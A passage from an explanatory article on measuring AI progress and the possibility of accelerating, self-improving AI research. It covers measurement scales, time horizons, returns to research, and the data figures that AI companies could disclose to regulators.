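The same progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of winning, and slowing towards a ceiling in the share of games won. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same problem. In the AI Futures Model, ECI points are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, so a steady gain of 15 points a year represents exponential growth in effective compute.

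How large an improvement looks also depends on whether it is measured by time horizon or success rate. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, halving its failure rate doubles its horizon. Doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours then raises its success rate on one-hour tasks only from 95.8% to 97.9%. A perfectly reliable model would have an infinite horizon, but Ord points out that it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. METR's longest tasks take only 16 hours, and METR says its current test can't measure longer horizons.

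Ord finds that the choice between a scale and its logarithm matters less for detecting a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the scale, and a company or regulator is likely to face that question first.

A finite record is also not enough to determine whether growth leads to a singularity, because that depends on all future turns. Returns above 1 today might fall next year, and weak returns might recover with a new approach to AI. Ord therefore treats measured returns as evidence for or against an explosion, not as proof. Further evidence comes from how the returns are changing and how much shorter turns can still get.

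Measurements are also too rough to show whether *r* is just above or just below 1. If λ, the response of progress to extra labour, is 1, then five doublings of software will make progress about 18% faster when *r* is 1.05 and about 17% slower when *r* is 0.95. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run is far too uncertain to reveal a difference that small.

### What laboratories could publish

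AI companies already hold much of the missing information. METR's researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the most uncertain part of their analysis is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They credit the companies with releasing a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026 and ask for more. The figures that METR, Ord, and Chan and colleagues want would together fill most of the gaps in the forecasts.

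| Figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Length of a turn, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Whether turns are getting shorter, and how close they are to a minimum |
| Research spending on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers | The returns to research, and whether experiments limit progress |
| Share of research contributions that AI produces | How much of the work the loop covers |
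| Yearly improvement in the efficiency of algorithms | Whether software progress is accelerating |
| Change in the rate of algorithmic progress with each more capable model | How strong the feedback is |

The share of work automated is the easiest of these to misread. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If each company defines "high-level supervision" for itself, outsiders cannot compare the companies' figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standardised reports to regulators and outside auditors. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must provide.

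The length of a turn is most informative alongside the gain per turn. Suppose a company's software used to double every six months and now doubles every three. If each turn still yields a doubling but takes half as long, the acceleration will end when turns reach their minimum length. If turns still take six months but now yield a fourfold gain, that limit doesn't apply, and the acceleration could continue until ideas become too hard to find or software nears its ceiling.
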